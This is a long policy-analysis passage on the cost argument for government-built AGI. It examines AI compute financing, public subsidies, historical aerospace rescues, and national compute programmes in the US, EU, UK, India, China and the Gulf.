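That evening, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. His reason, quoted in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*, was that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. Instead, he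 wanted the government to make it easier to get permits and generate power.

Altman also replied that day in a post quoted in CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that it should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a different matter. He also suggested that governments might build and own computing capacity for their own use, as some European governments already do on a smaller scale.

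Altman had given up less than it seemed, because he still wanted a wider tax credit. Business Day's *OpenAI’s Altman pushes US for wider Chips Act credit* (2025) reports that he repeated the request on 7 November. If the whole cost of a $1 trillion cluster qualified, a 35% credit would be worth $350 billion to its owner whether or not the owner got into financial trouble, while a guarantee might cost taxpayers nothing.

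Sacks's reason for refusing a bailout works when one developer fails, but it is weaker if lenders lose confidence in all of them at once, because the survivors may then be unable to take over the failed company's work. Warren raises a similar concern, pointing out that OpenAI's partners have borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so its failure could spread to them and their lenders. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and no technology company is too big to fail. That is a good argument against rescuing the company, but a weaker one against rescuing its creditors. In a crisis, a government might well rescue the lenders and let the AI developer go bankrupt.

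### A supplier's guarantee and public help with power

In 2026 OpenAI got a backstop from Nvidia for a data centre in Pike County, Ohio. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building the campus on the site of a former uranium-enrichment plant, to rent to OpenAI. Mint's *A $250 billion AI boost?*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in July that Nvidia was discussing guarantees of about $250 billion for a 10 GW campus. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so Nvidia's guarantees would let SoftBank borrow more cheaply.

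The companies settled on a smaller deal, in which Nvidia agreed in August to back a first phase of 4.25 GW (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). Its guarantees cover up to $105 billion, and in return it became the campus's exclusive chip supplier (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*). A supplier that gains sales from a project has a reason to take risks that an ordinary lender would refuse.

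Nvidia's promise is also narrower than the headline sum suggests. Each guarantee starts only when its building is ready for service, and Nvidia expects the first to begin in its 2029 financial year, which starts on 31 January 2028 (Perera, 2026, *Who Pays First*). Nvidia would make its main payment only if the tenant defaulted and did not fix the default within the time the lease allows. By November 2026 it had paid nothing under the guarantees.

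A private backstop of this kind is weakest when it is most needed, because if demand for AI collapsed, OpenAI might stop paying rent just as Nvidia's chip sales fell. A government can borrow through such a slump, which is the best reason to think private guarantees can't entirely replace public ones. Tech Trenches' *22 Cents on the Dollar* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company was "rigorously evaluating" future guarantees.

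The US government is contributing land and power in Ohio. Japan is paying $33 billion for 9.2 GW of gas generation on the federal site, under a trade agreement tied to lower US tariffs. WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* quotes an assistant energy secretary, Tim Walsh, who said the project involved no public dollars. The lower tariffs cost the Treasury some revenue. Washington didn't pay for the plant, but Mint reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had a key role in deciding which company would get the power, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also talked to him about the site. The government gained influence over developers without funding them, because it controlled scarce land and power.

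Elsewhere, the government has lent money for electricity. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft had agreed to buy for 20 years. In July 2026 it approved a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 transmission projects in Texas, where data centres are pushing up demand (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). Together the loans equal less than 1% of the four hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026. The borrowers are power companies, so the loans give the government no say in how anyone trains a model.

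State tax breaks are worth more to the builders. Texas expects its exemption for data centre equipment to cost $3.3 billion over its next two-year budget, and Ohio's cost an estimated $1.57 billion in 2025, over eleven times the state's forecast. Tech Trenches reports that Ohio's governor stopped considering new applications in May 2026, and that most Texas senators have signed on to a bill to repeal their state's exemption. Politicians seem to become less willing to help as the cost grows, which weakens the argument that they will pay for everything once the cost is high enough.

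### Bostrom's case for more owners

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for spreading the ownership of AI companies instead of nationalizing them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies build AGI and people all over the world can buy their shares. Foreign governments, even rivals of the United States, can buy shares too, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. The host government regulates the companies and can stop them from releasing unsafe products. It also promises not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

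Bostrom thinks property law is likely to hold up better than an institution governments invent in a hurry. Wide ownership also gives powerful people a personal reason to oppose a seizure. It gives rival countries a share of the profits, so they may feel less need to race. He considers the plan realistic because companies already develop AI under government regulation and sell shares to outsiders.

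He also claims that his model is fairer than a US government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the US. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Even if all Americans had equal stakes, a national project would have a worldwide Gini coefficient of about 0.96, while he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

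That is a small advantage, and it may not extend to control. One version of Bostrom's model has ordinary shares with one vote each and a special class with 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares were special, their holders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread too, but founders have good reasons to prefer that votes be concentrated.

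Bostrom's main concerns are conflict and legitimacy, but his proposal would also make AI development easier to fund. Developers could raise money from more people, and investors would accept a lower return if they had a credible promise against nationalization. A $1 trillion cluster has to earn $264 billion a year to give investors a 10% return over five years. If they see a 10% chance each year that the government will seize it without compensation, it has to earn about $351 billion a year. Talk of a coming state project could therefore help cause the funding gap that is supposed to make the project necessary.

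The promise is hard to make credible because a later Congress can repeal it. Bostrom suggests treaties and data centres in several countries to make a seizure more difficult. Aschenbrenner would object that foreign data centres make theft easier. Bostrom also concedes that very fast progress might require close contact between companies and officials, possibly in a public-private partnership. His model could therefore move towards the government project he wants to avoid.

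Since he wrote the paper, the industry has moved somewhat closer to his model. In June 2025 he listed Anthropic and xAI as private companies, but stock market investors can now buy shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which owns xAI. The developers let the public invest in order to raise money, without any pledge from Washington.

### Two aerospace projects in 1971

In the late 1960s Rolls-Royce agreed to develop a new jet engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar airliner. It promised Lockheed a fixed price, and the British government agreed to pay much of the expected development cost. By September 1970 Rolls-Royce put the development cost at about £170 million, far above its original estimate, and expected to lose money on every engine it sold. The government offered more help, but the company went into receivership in February 1971.

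Edward Heath's Conservative government, which had come to power promising not to rescue failing firms, then nationalized Rolls-Royce's aircraft-engine business. The company made engines for the Royal Air Force, foreign air forces and many airlines, and these customers needed spare parts and maintenance whatever happened to the RB211. The government bought the working business but not the car division. It kept the RB211 going only after Lockheed agreed to pay more for the engine.

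In 1963, President Kennedy announced a US government programme to develop a supersonic airliner, and Boeing later won the contract to build it. The companies wouldn't carry most of the risk, so the government agreed to pay at least three quarters of the development cost and hoped to recover the money from sales. In March 1971, with about $1 billion spent and no prototype finished, both houses of Congress voted to end the funding. Opponents objected to the aircraft's noise, possible damage to the atmosphere and doubtful economics. Boeing laid off thousands of workers and remained a private company.

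In both cases a single project cost more than private companies would or could pay, but only the British government ended up owning a company. If it had done nothing, it might have lost the maker of engines already in service, with no easy replacement. If Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner, Americans would lose an aircraft that nobody yet flew, and airlines could keep buying subsonic jets. Rolls-Royce's collapse also forced ministers to decide within days, while Congress could stop paying at any annual budget vote.

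A government can rescue even a company with important defence work without nationalising it, as the US did with Lockheed. The RB211 crisis left Lockheed close to bankruptcy, and in August 1971 Congress approved up to $250 million in loan guarantees, with a one-vote margin in the Senate. Lockheed's lenders kept lending, and the company finished the TriStar and later repaid the guaranteed loans. This was roughly the kind of help that Friar described in 2025.

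A trillion-dollar cluster that nobody has built yet is more like the supersonic airliner than Rolls-Royce. Its supporters could point to future benefits, but the armed forces don't already depend on it. An existing AI company could become more like Rolls-Royce if the armed forces depended on its models and couldn't switch to another developer's. With at least five frontier developers, that is hard to imagine for now, though mergers would make it more plausible.

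A rescue would also differ from the AGI project that the cost argument predicts. A government planning such a project pays for new capacity to reach AGI sooner or under its own control, while a government rescuing a company after a crash wants to keep existing services running. It could buy the company cheaply, which removes Belfield's objection that the companies would cost trillions. But chips and data centres would also be cheap for everyone, and a government would have little reason to order the most expensive cluster in history while many existing ones stood idle.

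A rescue could still turn into such a project. Rolls-Royce stayed in public ownership until 1987, and the state helped pay for new versions of its engines during that time. If Washington ever took over a bankrupt AI developer, the next budget would be more informative than the takeover itself. Money for salaries, electricity and existing customers would point to a rescue, while money for a much larger training cluster would mean the government had started building AGI itself.

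## Countries whose companies already cannot pay

The second premise of the cost argument is already true in most countries, because a frontier cluster costs more than their companies can raise. Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, and no technology company based in the European Union, the United Kingdom or India brings in enough cash to buy one like it. If high costs forced governments to build AGI, these governments should have been among the first to start.

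All three have spent public money on AI computing, but none has a government AGI project.

### What the EU, the UK and India are buying

The EU's main programme would support up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train big models. The terms are in the *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together. The EU has committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion, also to be matched, depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments are still negotiating. With both, public funding could reach €10 billion.

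Together the seven gigafactories must have the computing power of at least 220,000 H100 chips in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. Germany's JUPITER, the most powerful machine in the EU's existing network, has about 24,000. If the finished gigafactories only met the minimum, all seven together would have about 40% of the computing power Colossus 2 has today.

Groups of companies and other investors will build and run these machines. Governments won't own them, but public authorities will pay for computing time over five years as a "strategic anchor customer". A public oversight body has to approve large changes of ownership, but it doesn't decide what the customers train. If a government wants a whole site for one large training run, the operator only has to do its best to make room. In 100 days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about half the computation used to train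 Grok 4. Such a site probably won't be ready before late 2028 or 2029.

The public share may also turn out smaller than advertised. The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, so a consortium would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to collect the full €1 billion on offer for a large site. But EuroHPC JU roughly estimates that an entire site would cost €4 billion to €5 billion or more.

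Even these sums have been hard to arrange. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, called the latest delay to the tender very regrettable and said member states had asked for time to organise financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for the larger sites has since moved again, to 30 December 2026. Demand is also uncertain, as unnamed industry sources in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* doubt that many European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models.

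The British government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also lists £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in British firms and a £1.1 billion hardware plan, which includes a £750 million supercomputer for 2030. The University of Bristol runs Britain's largest AI machine today, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. It draws about 5 MW, while Colossus 2 can draw about 250 times as much. The 2030 target is 20 times Isambard-AI's rated speed, or about 110,000 such chips. The government funds the machines and sets the rules for who gets time on them. A group of British companies is building an open national model on Isambard-AI.

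India's cabinet approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with 103.7 billion rupees over five years, a little under half of it for computing. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 chips of various types. Private cloud companies own them, and the government pays part of the rent for the researchers and start-ups it selects. It chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. Colossus 2 could do the same work in about 12 hours. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions reports that the state may take a small stake in Sarvam in return for this support. Kalash wants such stakes to be passive, so that the public gets a share of the profits but no control over the models.

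Amazon plans $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, or about $600 million a day. The last column of the table shows how long Amazon would take to spend each programme's whole budget at that rate, assuming $1.15 to the euro, $1.33 to the pound and 90 rupees to the dollar.

| Programme | Public money | Period | Computing power | Who runs the machines | Amazon's capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
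| EU gigafactories, firm commitment | €2 billion | five years from opening | at least 220,000 H100-equivalents | industry-led consortia | 4 days |
| EU gigafactories, if the next budget allows | up to €10 billion | into the 2030s | at least 600,000 H100-equivalents | industry-led consortia | 19 days |
| UK public computing | £2 billion | to 2030 | about 110,000 H100-equivalents | mainly universities | 4 days |
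| IndiaAI Mission | 103.7 billion rupees | five years from 2024 | about 38,000 mixed chips | private cloud companies | 2 days |

The EU rows flatter the public sector, because private investors are supposed to pay for most of that computing power.

### The case for spending more

IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) describes a November 2026 open letter in which 59 European founders and scientists, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, asked the EU for a dedicated AI budget starting in 2028. "We cannot win a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets," they wrote, though they didn't name a sum. They want public money to attract a multiple of private investment, governments to act as customers, and new research institutes led by scientists. Even these campaigners are not asking governments to take over building frontier models.

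Others have proposed a joint European frontier laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that a "CERN for AI" would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. At the current price of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about one gigawatt of data centre, a little less than Colossus 2 has now, and leave almost nothing for researchers.

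In December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a much smaller laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year, which equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, a little under half the number in JUPITER. The laboratory intends to work on models of the physical world, simulation and new learning methods rather than chatbots.

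EFAI fits the cost argument badly. A consortium of states will own the laboratory, but private companies have pledged most of the resources announced so far, and there has been no large-scale public funding.

The stronger case for a European system is control. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International users regained access to the more widely available model on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Anyone could use the American GPS signal for free, but Washington could deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo.

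Galileo's history is also the best European precedent for the cost argument. The EU originally wanted private companies to pay for much of the system and operate it. When the companies wouldn't accept the risk, the EU decided in 2007 to pay for all of it and took charge. But the lack of private money had this effect only because European governments had already decided that they needed their own system. If the gigafactory tender fails, the EU could again pay for everything and take charge, though so far it has only extended the deadlines.

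### Last year's model for a tenth of the price

Woodward and Rogoyski think a determined state "can always build last year's model" but can't keep up with the leaders. The growth rates they cite give a rough estimate of the cost. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, and chips are also getting cheaper, so repeating a year-old training run costs about a quarter of its original price. Since the leading run now costs about 2.4 times what it did a year ago, a state could match last year's best model for about a tenth of what the leader now spends on a run.

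If the state kept its budget the same, after another year it would be about 17 months behind instead of 12. It would also need researchers who know how to train such a model, and even the richest companies have trouble finding them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state apart from the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier AI.

They recommend cheaper options for countries that start with little. Computers to run open models for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and staff to test and operate AI systems would cost tens of millions a year. With these, a country could keep using AI if a foreign supplier cut it off.

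How much it would lose depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that it recommends running on 64 or more chips. In tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. That difference may hardly matter for sorting documents or checking software, but it could matter a great deal for defence against an attacker who has the best model. The American government has also considered restricting Chinese open models, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies.

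Backing a national company costs a state more than using someone else's model, but the state doesn't have to run anything. Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, had raised about €2.8 billion by September 2025. Of that, €1.3 billion came from ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories. The French state's investment bank, Bpifrance, has a small stake. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from banks for a data centre near Paris.

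OpenAI's February 2026 funding round raised $110 billion, more than 30 times everything Mistral had raised from investors. With less money, Mistral trained cheaper models and sold them to businesses and governments that wanted a European supplier. France didn't take the company over to close the gap. In a December 2026 post reproduced by the Greek news site Enikos, President Emmanuel Macron said he wanted companies to invest and innovate, and governments to create the conditions for them to grow.

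### China and the Gulf states

China's government spends far more on AI than any in Europe. In 2025, Bank of America estimated that Chinese investment in AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with more than half, about $56 billion, coming from government and $24 billion from the large internet companies. Much state support goes to chip factories, data centres and cheap electricity, which help all developers, rather than to a single state laboratory.

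The best-known Chinese models come from companies that rely mainly on private money. Alibaba, which can draw on its shopping and cloud businesses, said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for the models that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for the final training run of one of them, V3, would cost $5.6 million. That excludes earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. Moonshot raised money from venture capital funds and Alibaba.

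Zhipu is a more mixed case, because investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities bought stakes in it before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. No published accounts show what the cheap power, land and loans are worth to these companies, so the state's real contribution to each model remains uncertain.

Chinese officials don't need to own or fund a developer to influence it. In 2025, regulators told large technology companies, including some that paid for chips from their own profits, to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. The Chinese government has a great deal of control whoever pays, so the link between payment and control in the last premise of the cost argument is weaker there.

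As costs rose in Abu Dhabi, the state's role changed in the opposite direction from the one the cost argument predicts. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, trained Falcon 180B, among the best open models of its time, on up to 4,096 chips. The state paid for the work and directed it, which was possible because training was still fairly cheap.

The larger sums that followed have gone mostly into projects run by private companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Its flagship is a planned 5 GW campus, where the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. HUMAIN, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans 2.2 GW of data centres for more than $100 billion and has agreed to build a site for xAI.

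These funds could afford a frontier cluster, but they have mostly chosen to rent out data centers and buy shares in developers, including American ones. Paying hasn't given them the final say either. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips.

### Governments that can rent

The EU could afford a frontier project if its members wanted one badly enough. In 2020 they agreed to borrow up to €750 billion to recover from the pandemic, 75 times the most public money the gigafactory programme would receive. They haven't treated AI as an emergency the way they did the pandemic. A shortage of private money therefore leaves governments with a choice rather than forcing them to start a project, and most have chosen to subsidise some computing, support a local company and rent the best models from abroad.

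The United States might decide differently. A European ministry that wants a frontier model can pay OpenAI or Anthropic for one, but if American developers could no longer afford to train the next generation, the US government would have to wait for costs to fall or turn to China. American companies already run Chinese open models, but the Pentagon is unlikely to depend on them. The US government can also borrow without agreeing a budget with 26 other countries.

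Washington would feel this more strongly if China kept building. Waiting would then look much more dangerous, and Congress might fund a cluster it would not otherwise have funded. If Chinese developers ran out of money at the same time, Americans would still have the best models in the world and could safely wait.

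## What a government could add

The US government can raise far more money than any company. It collects about $5.2 trillion a year in taxes, roughly seven times the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and it borrowed another $1.8 trillion in the 2025 financial year. But pensions, health care, defence and interest on the debt use up most of that. The fourth premise of the cost argument depends on how much the government could add to the companies' own spending on AI, and how much further they could get with the extra money.

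### An AI Manhattan Project on paper

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run such a project could carry out. In their scenario, the US government starts the project and pools the companies' AI chips. Spending on computation reaches the share of national output that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo Moon programme took at its peak. They assume political support and ask what chips and power would allow, without predicting that the project will happen.

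At Apollo's peak, the space agency NASA spent about 0.8% of US output, which in 2025 came to $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assume the project spends that much for three years, or $732 billion in all, with 80% going on hardware. At the price of Nvidia's H100, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, or one chip for about $45,000 (presumably with its share of the server). They expect chips to improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, so each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power in the second year and 1.69 times as much in the third. The project then uses all its chips for one run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

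0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.4 allows for chips doing only about 40% of the arithmetic they could do in theory. The 2 comes from using shorter, less precise numbers, which lets a chip do twice as many operations per second.

This run would use about 5,700 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which Berg and Ho put at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They give the ratio as 10,000, which fits the rounder figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the run in their introduction. They thought the project could reach that scale by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

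Berg and Ho's second calculation assumes no government money. If Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend, American buyers would spend around $230 billion a year on AI hardware, and the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They say that using all of them for 100 days would give 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, though the assumptions of their first calculation give about 1.9 × 10²⁹. A government could therefore get about as much computation by taking charge of chips that companies were going to buy, so the $244 billion a year wouldn't necessarily be extra spending.

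Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies were already planning to add 8.8 GW of gas generation in 2027, and 7.4 GW of it would cost only about $8 billion. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, much as the Manhattan Project used a top priority rating to get its supplies. Or it could expand a site such as Abilene and take the additional power it needs from nearby plants.

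The power estimate looks too low. At the current $38 billion per gigawatt, $732 billion buys about 19 GW of data centres. Berg and Ho include the 40% utilisation figure in their power calculation and seem to have reduced the electricity in proportion, but a chip doing 40% of its theoretical maximum arithmetic can still draw close to full power. A single 19 GW site would be more than eight times the size of Microsoft's Fairwater in 2028 and would need over twice the new gas capacity they counted on. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed somewhat.

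They acknowledge other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan might start the project, but it would also cut off most of the chips. Developers also need time for trial runs before they can train a model hundreds of times larger than the last one, and money does little to shorten that time.

No such project had started by late 2026, and the delay has made the plan less impressive. If the three-year project began in January 2027, better chips would raise its final training run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2029. But if companies increased the compute in their training runs fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, they would reach 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then without government help. An Apollo-sized budget would put the government ahead only if companies had slowed down, as they would if the cost argument is right. In that case, public money might make more difference than it would now.

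### Apollo, the bomb and the hyperscalers

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached 0.4% of US output in their peak years. Berg and Ho agree about the Manhattan Project but use twice that figure for Apollo, because they count all of NASA. Apollo cost about $3 billion in 1966, just under 0.4% of US output, which was a little over $800 billion. NASA's whole budget was nearly $6 billion, which also covered the Gemini flights, planetary probes and aircraft research. Using the narrower count would halve the AI project's budget to $122 billion a year.

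The table applies these shares to US output of $32 trillion in 2026, so the sums come out slightly higher than Berg and Ho's.

| Yearly spending | Share of US output | Equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| Apollo programme alone, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| All of NASA at Apollo's peak | 0.8% | $256 billion |
| A $1 trillion cluster built over three years | 1.0% | $333 billion |
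| Planned capex of the four hyperscalers, 2026 | 2.3% | $730 billion |

The four hyperscalers plan to spend about as much in 2026 as Berg and Ho's project would spend in three years. The companies are rivals and spend much of this money on things other than training, but even if only three quarters goes to AI, that is more than twice the project's yearly budget. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, which is close to the project's yearly budget.

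The government would have to spend far more than it did on Apollo to outspend the whole industry. Aschenbrenner expects it to do so, with Congress approving trillions of dollars. At $1 trillion a year, the project would take about 3% of US output and cost nearly as much as the Pentagon's regular budget.

### Using everyone's chips at once

A government could do more by pooling chips than by buying them. Berg and Ho calculate that putting American AI chips under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computation, even if it devoted the same fraction of its chips to its largest run as companies do. When training runs grow fourfold a year, that is a lead of 12 to 14 months. Much of the rest of the lead they estimate must come from using nearly all the chips for a single run. The government would need the authority to direct how companies use chips they have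 already bought, but it wouldn't have to buy many more.

More recent figures also suggest a large gain. About 75% of the AI computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data is in the United States. If the same share holds for the 15 million H100-equivalents that customers worldwide had received by late 2025, the United States has about 11 million, or seven times what Colossus 2 has. But the government would have to spread the run over many sites.

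Pooling would also have costs that Berg and Ho leave out. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped serving customers for 100 days, they would lose about $32 billion of revenue at their current rates, and some customers would not come back. Cloud companies would lose business too. The government could take a smaller share of the chips, but it would gain less. It would also have to compensate the owners or face them in court.

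If the government spent new money without pooling, it would bid for the same scarce chips as everyone else. Some of the money would just raise prices until chipmakers opened more factories. Berg and Ho concede that they ignored this effect.

The government can also borrow more cheaply than a company, but this saves little on a cluster because most of the annual cost is the chips wearing out. If the Treasury borrowed at 4.5%, a $1 trillion cluster would cost about $228 billion a year, 14% less than the $264 billion that private investors would want.

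No company can keep building AI for long without the prospect of revenue, but a government doesn't need paying customers. It could continue after investors had given up on AI revenue, or train a model it never meant to sell.

The government also owns land. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army offered developers of data centres and power plants long leases on sites at nine bases. The Army won't consider proposals for a data centre without a power plant. The developers would pay for the buildings, so the Army is offering to help with a shortage at almost no cost to the Treasury.

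### What Washington has paid for so far

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was the US government's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with about $200 million of hardware. That year companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data. By March 2025 they owned about 80%, while governments and universities had about 15%. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing. Companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so the true public share is probably lower than 15%.

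The two most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, compared with $7 billion for the hardware in xAI's Colossus. El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's speed in March 2025 and has about 3% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The leading company systems were growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, and the leading public ones by 1.9. The public machines were funded for scientific research and weren't expected to keep pace with commercial ones.

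The Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, is the US programme that people most often compare to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to speed up scientific research with AI rather than build AGI. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, which covers 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models.

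The Department of Energy awarded $320 million for the Genesis Mission's computing platform and offered about $294 million to research teams. Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* finds that most of this came from the department's regular budget rather than new funding.

For 2027, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The money would have come from unspent infrastructure funds, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026), and the same request would also have cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion. Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request. A Senate draft from November offers at most $467.8 million for Genesis work. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting its impact.

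The Pentagon has asked for far more. Its 2027 request includes $46 billion, to be spent over several years, for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That seems to include a $29.5 billion plan for supercomputers and data centres secure enough for classified work, described in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

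The last column of the table shows how much data centre capacity each sum would buy at $38 billion per gigawatt if all of it were spent on construction. Much of the Genesis money pays for research instead.

| Programme | Sum | Status in late November 2026 | Data centre it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis work in the Senate draft | up to $467.8 million | not yet law | 12 MW |
| Energy Department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | both chambers rejected it | 32 MW |
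| Genesis, all federal agencies | over $5 billion | committed | over 130 MW |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure | $46 billion | requested | 1,200 MW |
| Berg and Ho's project | $732 billion | hypothetical | 19,000 MW |

With the full $46 billion, the Pentagon could build something the size of Colossus 2. This is the only government request on the scale of a frontier developer. But the plan spreads the machines over several sites, and the Pentagon wants more computing power as it brings companies' models into planning, logistics and combat. It hasn't said it wants to train a frontier model, and it made the request while companies were still raising record sums.

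### Getting the money through Congress

Congress votes on most of this spending one year at a time, and in the Senate a regular spending bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes. A three-year project would have to win that vote three times unless Congress approved all the money at the start. When Congress misses its deadline, a stopgap law usually funds agencies at the previous year's level, and they generally can't start new programmes. In late November 2026 the Department of Energy was funded by a stopgap that ran until 11 December.

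Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Republicans used it to approve about $150 billion of extra defence money in the 2026 budget cycle. The administration wanted to use it again for a $350 billion package that includes the $46 billion for AI. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that this would avoid giving Democrats other spending in return.

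By November the package was at risk of failing. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, wasn't sure he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. House Republicans said the package had no chance without spending cuts, and many didn't want to add to the national debt in their last weeks in power, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Lose Hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026), which quotes Axios. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

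The Senate's spending committee tried to save part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defence bill. MeriTalk lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as priorities for this money, but doesn't mention the AI infrastructure. Lawmakers seem to have put weapons ahead of it.

Another $244 billion of spending would have increased the federal deficit in the 2025 financial year by about 14%. Borrowing the full $732 billion at 4.5% would add $33 billion a year in interest, on top of the roughly $970 billion in net interest that the government paid in 2025. The United States could afford that, but lenders might also want a higher rate on everything else it borrows. It owes investors more than $30 trillion, so a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the average rate would eventually cost another $30 billion a year.

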